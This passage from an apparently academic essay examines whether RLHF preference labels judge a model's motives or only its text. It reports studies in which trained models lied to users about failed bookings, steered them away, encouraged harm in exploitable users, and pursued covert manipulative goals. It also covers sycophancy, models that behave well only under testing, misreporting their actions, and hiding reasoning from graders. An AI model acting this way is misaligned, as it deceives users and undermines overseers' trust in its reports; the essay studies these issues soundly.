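Researchers have measured the techniques in a model's answers and the changes in people who read them, but have had much less success measuring a model's aims.

An early experiment showed that a model can learn manipulative techniques without being told to use them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, who wanted therapy, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or a discussion of politics. The researchers designed the tasks so that the model could easily get some good ratings by behaving harmfully. In the booking task, for example, users couldn't see that the booking system had failed, and tended to give poor ratings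 if the assistant admitted it.

Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the therapy task, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for this, even when they were only 2% of users, and it treated the others properly.

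These mostly measure technique, since a language model judged whether the answers contained lies or nudges. In the advice task, the researchers also measured an effect, the share of simulated users who went on to make the harmful choice. They looked for signs of an aim in the reasoning the trained model wrote before answering. This reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it included plans to manipulate users for their own supposed benefit. Taken at face value, this would make the model more paternalistic than exploitative. But Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about its intent.

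The experiment used ratings from users, not from the raters who supply most preference labels. A model normally has no information about the rater who will compare its answers, so it can't learn to single out gullible raters. It could still learn a technique that works on raters in general.

Two studies from March 2026 used real people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then discussed it with the model for at least five turns. The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and also instructed it to use manipulative techniques in one condition and not to deceive anyone in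 another. Instead of talking to the model, a third group read cards that favoured one side.

To measure technique, the researchers used a language model to detect eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. They had checked its judgments against human annotations of 499 answers. In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the tested model's answers contained at least one cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Appeals to guilt were among the three most common cues.

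The experiments measured effect by whether participants changed their opinions and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four outcomes. The version instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many answers as the other, but the two versions' effects did not differ significantly. In the finance and health experiments, instructions to manipulate did help on some outcomes.

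Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing someone's capacity to reason, but neither of their measures tests whether the model acted deliberately. An appeal to guilt counts as a cue whatever produced it, and a change of opinion counts as an effect even if a good argument caused it. The researchers know the model's goal because they wrote it into the prompt.

The second study, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), compared techniques with effects in each conversation. In it, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. They rated a related claim from 0 to 100, talked with the model for five to ten turns, and then rated the claim again. Someone who chose to say that they felt lonely, for instance, rated the claim that AI can provide emotional support. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim that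 served other interests, such as making the user dependent on it. Others had a hidden aim meant to help the user, or no hidden aim. In three of the six conditions, the model also had personal information about the user.

Participants' ratings moved by about 16 points on average, up or down. The researchers then scored every conversation with methods that others had developed to detect manipulation, lying or unethical persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and only weakly, at 0.137. The other correlations fell between −0.05 and 0.04. Pure noise in the changes doesn't explain these low correlations, because language models could partly predict the changes. When the researchers gave four models the conversation and the first rating and asked them to predict the second, their predicted changes correlated with the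 real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

*AI Overviews Land Google In Hot Water*, a July 2026 issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, suggests as an explanation that people may notice and reject a crude tactic but miss a gentle, personal nudge. Alternatively, the detectors may have done badly because some were designed for other material, such as film dialogue and court transcripts. In either case, raters should be cautious about reading "manipulative" as a claim about an answer's effect. A rater can see that the line about heartbroken reporters appeals to guilt, but that is poor evidence of how many subscribers it would keep, since it might make some cancel faster.

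Shen and colleagues measured effects and scored techniques, but they too supplied the aims. They treat whether an answer is manipulative as a separate question from whether it is morally wrong, since a model might secretly steer a lonely person towards calling a friend. A rater who learned of this might call the answer manipulative and still see good will in it, either the model's or that of whoever wrote its instructions.

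### The designer's will

Someone might object that a text can be manipulative without having a will. We call a political pamphlet manipulative because its author wrote it to play on people's fears. By the same reasoning, an answer can be manipulative because of the people who designed the system, and a rater can call it manipulative without making any claim about the model's attitudes.

This describes some answers well. If the newspaper's hidden instructions told the assistant to make departing readers feel guilty, then the newspaper is the manipulator, much as the researchers were in the 2026 experiments. But a rater who calls the answer manipulative for this reason is still judging a will, the newspaper's rather than the model's, and would be mistaken if the newspaper had given no such instruction.

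There may also be no suitable human will behind the answer. Unlike a pamphleteer, who chooses every sentence, the newspaper's staff may not have chosen the line about the reporters. Williams and colleagues didn't tell their model to talk users out of booking flights; it learned to do so after they had tried to make it behave better. They had deliberately built an experiment in which such things could happen, but a company that trained its assistant on customers' ratings could get the same result without wanting it or thinking of it.

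The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that a system may be manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. A newspaper that rewarded its assistant for every reader the assistant kept, and never checked how it kept them, would be taking too little care, and its readers could reasonably resent the newspaper.

The proposal gives odd results, though, as a test of whether an answer is manipulative. Suppose two newspapers' assistants send the same line about heartbroken reporters. One newspaper tested its assistant thoroughly for guilt trips and happened to miss this one, while the other did no testing. Under the proposal, only the second newspaper's assistant manipulated its reader, although both readers saw the same words and felt the same guilt. The difference in care affects which newspaper deserves blame, but it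 seems a poor reason to describe the two answers differently.

Other philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like", in Sven Nyholm's phrase. This may be the best account of what a careful rater means by "manipulative". The second answer affects the subscriber as a manipulator's words would, which is enough reason for the rater to prefer the first, whether or not anyone disregarded her. To accuse someone of disregard, the rater would need more than the two completions, which don't show whether the newspaper asked for the guilt trip, overlooked it or had tried to prevent it.

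## What people judge when they judge machines, and what preference data records

People often judge someone's motives on very little evidence. Raters may therefore react to a motive they think they see, even though two completions rarely reveal why a model wrote what it did. Psychologists have measured how much moral judgments depend on what an agent believed and wanted, and how much on what happened. Some have made the same comparison for judgments of machines, and other researchers have looked for patterns in what raters choose when they label preferences.

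### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked people about Jenny, who welds metal that her partner is holding. Depending on the version of the story, Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to join the metal. She either expects the heat to reach the hand or has no idea that it will. The metal then either burns her partner or, because the partner happens to let go, does no harm. Cushman used all eight combinations of these possibilities, did the same with seven other stories, and recruited 160 people for each question he asked.

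The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained. Interactions and error account for the rest.

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

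Whether anyone got hurt hardly affected how wrong people thought the behaviour was, but it strongly affected how much blame and punishment they thought it deserved. The law can work the same way. Cushman imagines two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who both skid on a snowy road. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison.

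This complicates the idea that blame responds only to quality of will. Some participants may have used "blame" to mean only that Jenny caused the burn, as when we blame rain for a cancelled picnic. Cushman doubts this because nobody punishes rain, and participants' answers about punishment followed the outcome almost as closely as their answers about blame. A Strawsonian could reply that people sometimes blame others unfairly for bad luck. But if people ordinarily blame others for harm as well as motive, a rater who marks an answer down for the damage it could do might still be blaming the model.

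Belief mattered more than desire for every question. As Cushman points out, it is wrong to serve a guest cake you believe is poisonous, even if you don't want to hurt them. If people judged a model as they judged Jenny, it would be most useful to tell them what the model believed. Researchers can at least estimate this by asking the model neutral questions, as Ren and colleagues did.

In a further experiment, Jenny's partner let go of the metal but then picked up a different hot piece and got burned anyway. People blamed Jenny less for trying to burn her partner in this story than when nobody got hurt, though her intentions were the same. Cushman explains this by proposing that we judge through two processes at once. In one, we start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, we start from an action and examine what the agent had in mind. When somebody else caused the harm,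 the first process leads us to excuse Jenny.

If this is right, a rater has to imagine an injury, a belief or desire behind the completion, or both. A completion in a rating task has usually not harmed anyone yet, so there is no injury to trace back to its cause. There is also no stated belief or desire to examine.

A bad outcome may also change what people think the agent had in mind, which Kupfer and colleagues (2026) describe as "backwards inference" in *Mental states*. A rater who pictures a customer with a ruined phone might conclude that the assistant didn't care. Later research supports the broader finding that intention and outcome both matter. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, a conceptual replication that tracked participants' mouse movements, found that people punished an agent more severely if the act was intentional, if harm followed and if the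 agent had caused it.

### The same act by a person or a machine

Cushman's agents were all human. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States short stories about matters such as accidents, job applications and insults to the flag. They told some participants that a person had acted and others that a machine had done the same thing. Participants then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional the action was, and the researchers put each rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

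Using more than 27,000 responses, they then modelled how wrongness (W) depends on perceived harm (H) and perceived intention (I). In one version, leaving out a constant and an error term, the results were:

- for machines, W = 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI;
- for humans, W = 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI.

The last term, harm multiplied by intention, is larger for humans. When an action does the greatest possible harm, going from completely unintentional to fully intentional adds 0.35 to its predicted wrongness if a person did it, but only about 0.14 if a machine did. When an action is completely unintentional, going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.18 for a person and 0.35 for a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

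The summary overstates the difference between how people judge humans and machines. On these figures, intent has about two-fifths as much effect on judgments of machines as on judgments of humans, though Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* goes further than the summary and calls it irrelevant for machines. Harm also matters a great deal when people judge each other. By itself, it explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines, while intention by itself explained at most 2%. The low figure for intention makes sense because people also do good things on purpose. In some of the stories, someone deliberately corrected an unfair hiring decision, and intention made those actions seem better.

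A deeper problem with comparing these results to Cushman's is that Cushman told participants what Jenny believed and wanted, whereas Hidalgo and colleagues asked participants how intentional an action seemed. Someone who thinks an action is wrong may rate it as more intentional for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues admit that changing the agent from a person to a machine affected the ratings of harm and intention as well as wrongness, and they call using all three in one model a "heroic assumption".

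Their participants ascribed some intention to machines, usually less than to people but more in stories about car accidents. If a tree fell in front of a car, they tended to excuse a human driver as unlucky but to treat a self-driving car as having made an error. When an employer or a school discriminated, they judged a human more harshly than a machine. Participants with a degree saw machine actions as less intentional than those who had only finished high school, so a company that hires graduates as raters may get slightly different judgments.

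Earlier studies of robots have had mixed results. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews a study in which participants blamed a robot almost as much as a human colleague if the researchers had described it as autonomous, but only about as much as features of the environment if they had described it as non-autonomous. In another study it reviews, people held a partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency, whether it was a person, a computer or a robot. Some results may also be hard to replicate. In one well-known experiment, people blamed a human for diverting a runaway train to kill one miner instead of four, but blamed a robot for failing to divert it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference.

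Applying these findings directly to preference labels would be risky. Participants in these studies read stories about burned hands and car crashes and said how wrong someone's behaviour was. Raters are paid to compare two texts, often with little at stake beyond the quality of the writing, and their guidelines mostly concern the texts and their effects. These differences should make raters think less about motives than the participants did. However, some raters spend hours talking to the system they judge, and Stedtler and Leventi cite research by Nass and Moon in which people responded to computers socially, such as by being polite, without being aware of it. A rater might therefore feel insulted by a chatbot while sincerely denying that it can insult anyone. Hidalgo and colleagues also collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few of their participants could have had a long conversation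 with a machine.

### What predicts a rater's choice

Researchers can also start from the labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness data that Anthropic had published the year before. They asked GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice:

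probability that the rater chose A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is that feature's weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

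GPT-4 could judge only whether an answer sounded empathetic, and a reward model trained on such data has the same limit. If some raters rejected answers because they suspected contempt, the data would show only that answers with a certain kind of wording tended to lose. A rater's judgment of the model's will can affect training, but only through the wording that prompted it.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked at agreement again in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In people, sycophancy is the fault of flattering others to get something from them, but the paper defines it by what an answer does, which is to endorse a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The researchers used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In Anthropic's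 data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

Much of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Chatbot Arena voters may have picked what they personally liked, while the Community Alignment raters may have thought more about values. If so, raters can label the same pair of answers differently because they think they are answering different questions.

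Other methods find the features automatically. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), the features that counted most in favour of an answer in Anthropic's data were that it "includes educational content" and has clear, distinct sections. Implying a misunderstanding counted heavily against it. These are like the pianist's right and wrong notes. In a second dataset, based on Reddit votes, conveying surprise had the largest weight. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of preferences accounts for much of what raters choose across topics.

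None of this shows why a rater made a particular choice. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes a method that tries to recover the reason by asking a model such as GPT-4o what probably led to each label. That model must pick one item under each of five headings: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. It therefore gives five reasons even when the rater had none, and no heading covers the motives of the model being judged.

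*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a way to turn a set of labels into written principles that would explain them. But, as with Anthropic's AI graders, very different principles can favour the same answers. The more detailed method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) helps a little, because a developer can use it to see whether raters reward a feature everywhere or only in answers on certain topics. If raters liked warmth in conversations about grief but not in tax advice, the method could show that, but not whether they thought the warmth was sincere.

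### Labels without a settled judgment

Raters may often have no view about which answer is better, though the discussion so far assumes they do. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared their own choices with those of Anthropic's crowdworkers on about 320 pairs. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, and they had let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word. They also discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference and treated the rest as equally strong. The published labels therefore contain no ties and don't record how strongly raters preferred the answers they chose.

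Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real opinion, and that in 14 the rater had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed relevant at the time.

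They also analyzed a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version of the same request at 0. Less consistent raters gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

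That doesn't mean 18.6% of preference labels are wrong. The raters scored users' requests, not a model's answers, and didn't have to choose between two texts. Choosing may be easier, because a rater who feels generous one day may score everything higher and still prefer the same answer. The change also doesn't show that the consistent raters were right, since someone can be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model. They worry most about value judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral. Words like "manipulative" are also likely to come up in those judgments.

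If a rater picks an answer only because the task requires a choice, the rater isn't judging the output or anyone's will, so neither view can be true of every label. A developer can still train on that label, because a reward model learns from it whether or not the rater meant anything by it. But an opinion that a rater forms on the spot can still be a judgment of the text, or of whoever wrote it, even if it might have gone the other way an hour later. Resentment usually forms on the spot too, as when a stranger steps on someone's foot.

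Consistency checks would also miss disagreement about what a word means, which is the disagreement that matters most here. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and that each may apply the word with perfect consistency. Similarly, two raters would both pass any consistency check if one always used "deceptive" on the effect reading and the other always used it on the attitude reading.

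Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labels may also partly record raters' own condition. They hypothesize that people who spend their days on distressing material may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate at once. They propose a plan for testing this but present no new data from raters. They draw their evidence of strain mainly from content moderators and say that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited.

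If strain makes raters favor comforting answers, even a small shift in their labels could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that raters would normally split evenly between two answers, but strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one, and a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain. The comforting answer then wins 53% of the time (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15). Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove the extra three points, because the strained raters all lean the same way. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score the comforting answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple. The formula describes an ideal result that real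 training may not reach.

A bias of this kind would make labels less reliable, but it wouldn't change what they are about. A tired teacher who marks an essay too harshly is still marking the essay. Likewise, exhaustion may lead a rater to wrongly call an answer heartless, but the rater may still mean it as an accusation.

### Rating the same answers with different motives

Cushman varied what Jenny believed and wanted while keeping her action the same. The studies of preference data described above didn't vary the model's apparent motive while keeping its completions the same, so they can't show whether raters dislike certain wording or the motive it suggests. An experiment could test this by giving raters the same pairs of answers with different accounts of why the model wrote them.

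The two replies in each pair would have to be close in quality, because almost everyone should prefer an accurate reply to a false one whatever the motive, which leaves no room for motive to affect the choice. Suppose a customer asks which of two phones to buy. One answer recommends the cheaper phone, the other recommends the more expensive one, and both give good reasons. The researchers tell one group of raters that the assistant recommended the more expensive phone because it suited what the customer had said. They tell a second group that it recommended whichever phone earned the shop more, and they tell a third group nothing about the motive. Because an assistant that favours the shop's profit might also give bad advice, the researchers tell every group that an independent expert has checked both answers and that the shop has since withdrawn the assistant.

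If the second group chose the more expensive phone less often than the first, the motive would have affected the label. If both groups made the same choices but the second called the answer "manipulative" more often, the motive would have affected only how raters describe their choices. The researchers could also tell some raters that a human shop assistant wrote the answers, to test whether motives matter less when the writer is a machine, as Hidalgo and colleagues' results suggest. They could also show each rater a few pairs twice, to measure how often choices change when the pair is the same.

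A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because a rater who hears that an assistant was trying to earn money for a shop may be angry with the shop rather than the assistant. The researchers would also have to ask raters whom they blame, and some might answer that they blame no one and just don't like being sold things.

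## Two answers from one model, and one answer given for different reasons

A rater who cares about motives may still be unable to express a judgment of them in a preference label. In the simplest comparison, one model writes both answers to the same prompt. If the model has a will at all, the same will seems to be behind both answers, so the rater has no second will to rank it against. A model could also write the same answer for good or bad reasons, and the answer would get the same label either way. Either fact could support an argument that labels can't judge the will, though each argument proves less than it first seems to.

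### One author, two answers

The newspaper's assistant wrote two answers to the subscriber who wanted to cancel. One reminded her to save her articles, and the other said that the reporters would be heartbroken. If two employees had written them, she could reasonably think better of one employee than the other. But if one model wrote both, preferring one answer doesn't rank its writer above another, just as a teacher can be sure which of a pupil's two drafts is better without ranking the pupil.

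How often both answers come from one model depends on the developer. Bai and colleagues showed Anthropic's crowdworkers two responses at each turn that "may come from the same model, or two different models". Glaese and colleagues likewise showed raters of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow statements that could come from one model or from different models. Anthropic also retrained its models on fresh labels about once a week in the last stage of its project. A rater who compares an older model's answer with a newer model's could be ranking two wills.

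Even when answers come from different authors, ranking the answers needn't mean ranking the authors' wills. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose high-quality answers and asked crowdworkers to compare them with a trained model's. The crowdworkers preferred the model's answers about 57% of the time, though the researchers warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks. The result may reflect the quality of the writing, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that the writers cared less about the people they were helping.

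### What the score leaves out

Developers commonly convert labels into scores with a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Let r(A) and r(B) be the scores that a reward model gives to two completions for the same prompt. The formula for the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reminder about saved articles is A and scores 2, while the guilt trip is B and scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the reminder 73% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the reminder and 1.31 if the rater picked the guilt trip, in which case training changes the scores more.

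The table shows what the formula predicts for some other scores.

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Chance that a rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| −3 | −4 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. If a developer added 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt, the predictions would stay the same, so the labels don't determine which scores count as good or bad.

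This means that when both answers are bad, one still wins. If one completion tells the subscriber that the reporters will be heartbroken and the other invents a cancellation fee, a rater will probably pick the guilt trip. The label looks the same as one from a comparison in which a good answer beat a mediocre one. Training on it makes the guilt trip more likely relative to the invented fee, which is a limited improvement because the guilt trip is still a bad answer.

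Blame doesn't normally need a comparison. Someone can resent a salesman without thinking of a better one. Strawson described a demand for a reasonable degree of goodwill, which a person can meet or fail to meet. Two contemptuous answers would both fail to meet it, but a labeler comparing them would still mark one as better.

The formula also makes the argument about one author more exact. Suppose a rater's opinion of an answer, r, is the sum of an opinion of the text, q, and an opinion of the model's general will, w. If the same model wrote both answers, then r(A) = q(A) + w and r(B) = q(B) + w, so r(B) − r(A) = q(B) − q(A) and w cancels out. The formula therefore predicts the same choices from a rater who despises the model and one who adores it, if they agree about the texts. If different models wrote the answers, w could differ between them, and that difference would affect the label.

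A yes-or-no label works differently, because a rater asked whether an answer broke a rule, as Sparrow's raters were, can say yes about every answer. A common formula for such labels is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the score of a single answer. A score of 2 gives an 88% chance that the rater reports a violation, and a score of −3 gives about 5%. Adding 100 to every score would now ruin the predictions, because a score of zero means the rater is equally likely to say yes or no. According to Glaese and colleagues, the developers of two other chatbots, LaMDA and BlenderBot 3, also collected absolute scores instead of comparisons.

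A question such as "Does this answer show contempt for the user?" therefore suits a yes-or-no label better than a comparison. But a yes-or-no label can also be about the text alone, as with "Is this answer longer than 200 words?"

A rater who compares two answers may also judge each one separately. The rater may decide that one answer is contemptuous and the other is not, and choose accordingly. The formula limits only what the preference label can record, so the label shows the choice without those separate judgments.

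### Better and worse will in one agent

A defender of the view that labels judge the will can reply that an agent's will can change during a day. A nurse may be gentle with her first patient and contemptuous towards her last. The last patient has reason to resent her, and we can compare her treatment of the two without comparing her to anyone else. Strawson wrote about the will that people show in what they do, and that will may last no longer than a single remark. If each completion is an act, the same model could show more regard for the subscriber in one than in the other. The formula would then need separate values, w(A) and w(B), which wouldn't cancel.

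The same act can also show good will to one person and ill will to another. Bai and colleagues had raters try to get the model to help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery. An answer that helped would serve the user but endanger the bank's staff. The researchers found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness labels, and vice versa. This would be strange if both kinds of label measured how good the model's will was overall. They could still measure its good will towards different people, but a simpler explanation is that the researchers asked raters two different questions, and refusing a dangerous request is usually unhelpful to the person who made it.

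The reply seems right about nurses, but something presumably changed between her patients, such as her growing tired or the last one being rude to her. When a model writes two completions for one prompt, it starts from the same parameters and the same text, and the difference comes from chance. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software draws one at random. Suppose that after listing the steps for cancelling, the assistant gives a 70% probability to "You'll" and 30% to "Our". If the software draws "You'll", the answer continues with the saved articles, and if it draws "Our", the answer continues with the heartbroken reporters.

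Suppose a clerk rolls a ten-sided die before each reply. If he rolls one to seven, he reminds the customer to save her articles, and if he rolls eight to ten, he tries to make her feel guilty. A customer who gets the reminder has no reason to think he respects her more than the next customer, because he was ready to treat either of them either way. We might well blame him for using the die, but then we would have to blame him equally whatever he rolled. Cushman's two drunk drivers also differed only by luck, although their luck affected what they hit, while the clerk's affects what he does.

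If the assistant is like the clerk, the fault to criticise is its 30% rate of guilt-tripping. A rater can't see that rate in one pair of answers. A sample of a hundred completions would contain about thirty guilt trips, and counting them would reveal much more about the assistant than deciding which of two answers is better.

Some philosophers would say that the comparison with dice would also count against free human choices, which they think are undetermined too. Robert Kane describes a businesswoman who is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to the meeting. Kane thinks that nothing settles in advance which she will do, but that she will be responsible either way because she will be acting on her own reasons. Critics reply that if nothing about her explains why she stopped, she was merely lucky to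 have stopped.

Even if Kane is right, his argument helps the assistant's accuser only if the assistant resembles the businesswoman. She has two concerns, and each outcome expresses one of them. A draw between "You'll" and "Our" may not express a concern at all, since either word could begin an innocent sentence, such as "Our help page explains how to save your articles."

We can learn more about the model from what it does after the draw. It calculates the next probabilities from all the text so far, including the word that chance has just supplied. If it nearly always continues from "Our" to the heartbroken reporters, we learn something about the model, just as we learn something about a person who asks for a loan whenever money happens to come up. Chance may pick the first word without settling the rest, so two completions could differ in how the model continued from the words it already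 had, and not only in which words it drew.

The reply is stronger for models that write out reasoning before they answer. In one run the reasoning might settle on telling the subscriber what she would lose, and in another on keeping her by any means that worked. If the reasoning guided the answers, the model gave weight to different considerations in the two runs, and Scanlon would say this affects the meaning of what it did. Chance would still have influenced which considerations came up, but chance also influences which thoughts occur to people.

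When one model wrote both answers, their shared authorship is therefore a good objection to the idea that a label ranks the lasting character of models. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a label ranks the will shown in each answer as a separate act. But to rank that, a rater would have to detect, from two short texts, a difference that may come from a single random draw.

### Kant's shopkeeper

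In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. Kant points out that his honesty doesn't show that he acts from duty, because honesty is also good for business. If he is honest only for profit, he does the right thing but his action has no moral worth.

In the waterproof phone case, a bad answer could have innocent or guilty causes. Kant's example is harder for a rater because nothing is wrong with what the customer receives. Suppose two assistants send the subscriber identical reminders about her saved articles. One wants to spare her a loss, if it can want anything. The other sends reminders because raters have rewarded them, and would have sent guilt trips if raters had rewarded those. A rater who prefers the first assistant's reminder to some other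 answer has to prefer the second's too, because the text is the same.

A reward model has the same limitation because it receives only the prompt and the answer, not the reasons behind the answer. It gives identical answers to the same prompt identical scores, even if the model had different reasons for them.

A label could still be about the will, since a verdict can be about more than the judge has seen. If a rater means a label as praise for the assistant's honesty, Kant's example shows that the rater has poor evidence for that praise, but not that the rater was really praising the text.

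It does give developers a reason not to treat such labels as a measure of motive. A profit-seeking shopkeeper would earn the same labels as a dutiful one, but might behave very differently if a child came in whose parents never checked the change. A model that behaved well only during tests would be like a shopkeeper who gave correct change only when someone was watching. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, offers early guidelines for arguing that a training run is safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress.

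Such a test can reveal a difference in behaviour but leave the motive unclear. A driver who slows down when she sees a police car may fear a fine, or the police car may have reminded her that she was near a school.

Sometimes a rater can't tell what the model did. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. A completion that says "I checked the refund policy" reads the same whether or not the model checked it. With a record of the model's actions, a rater could tell whether it had checked the policy, but not why a model that had checked it told the truth about it.

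### Letting the rater read the reasoning

A rater might judge an assistant's motives better by reading its written reasoning. If the assistant wrote, "She could lose her saved articles, so I should warn her," the rater would have some evidence of concern for the subscriber. If it wrote, "Warnings like this get high ratings," the rater would have some evidence that it resembled the shopkeeper who is honest for profit. Two assistants with identical final answers could then get different labels, because the rater would be judging different texts.

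But the rater would still be reading text, and would have to judge how well it reflected the process that produced the answer. Williams and colleagues warned about this problem when they found their model justifying harmful advice as good for the user. A shopkeeper's diary is better evidence of his motives than his prices are, but he may also deceive himself when he writes it.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend not showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders, which counts against using the reasoning in this way when the rater is an AI model. The purpose is to keep the reasoning useful for detecting bad behaviour, since rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks could make it less informative.

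OpenAI has not always managed this. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's admission that graders had access to the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis of the accident.

If developers follow the guideline, a monitoring system may read a model's reasoning and notice that the model plans to mislead someone, but the grader whose score trains the model will see only the results. The grader will therefore lack the best evidence of why the model gave its answer. It could still guess at a motive from the answer, as a customer might guess at the shopkeeper's, but it couldn't reward the model for its written reasons.

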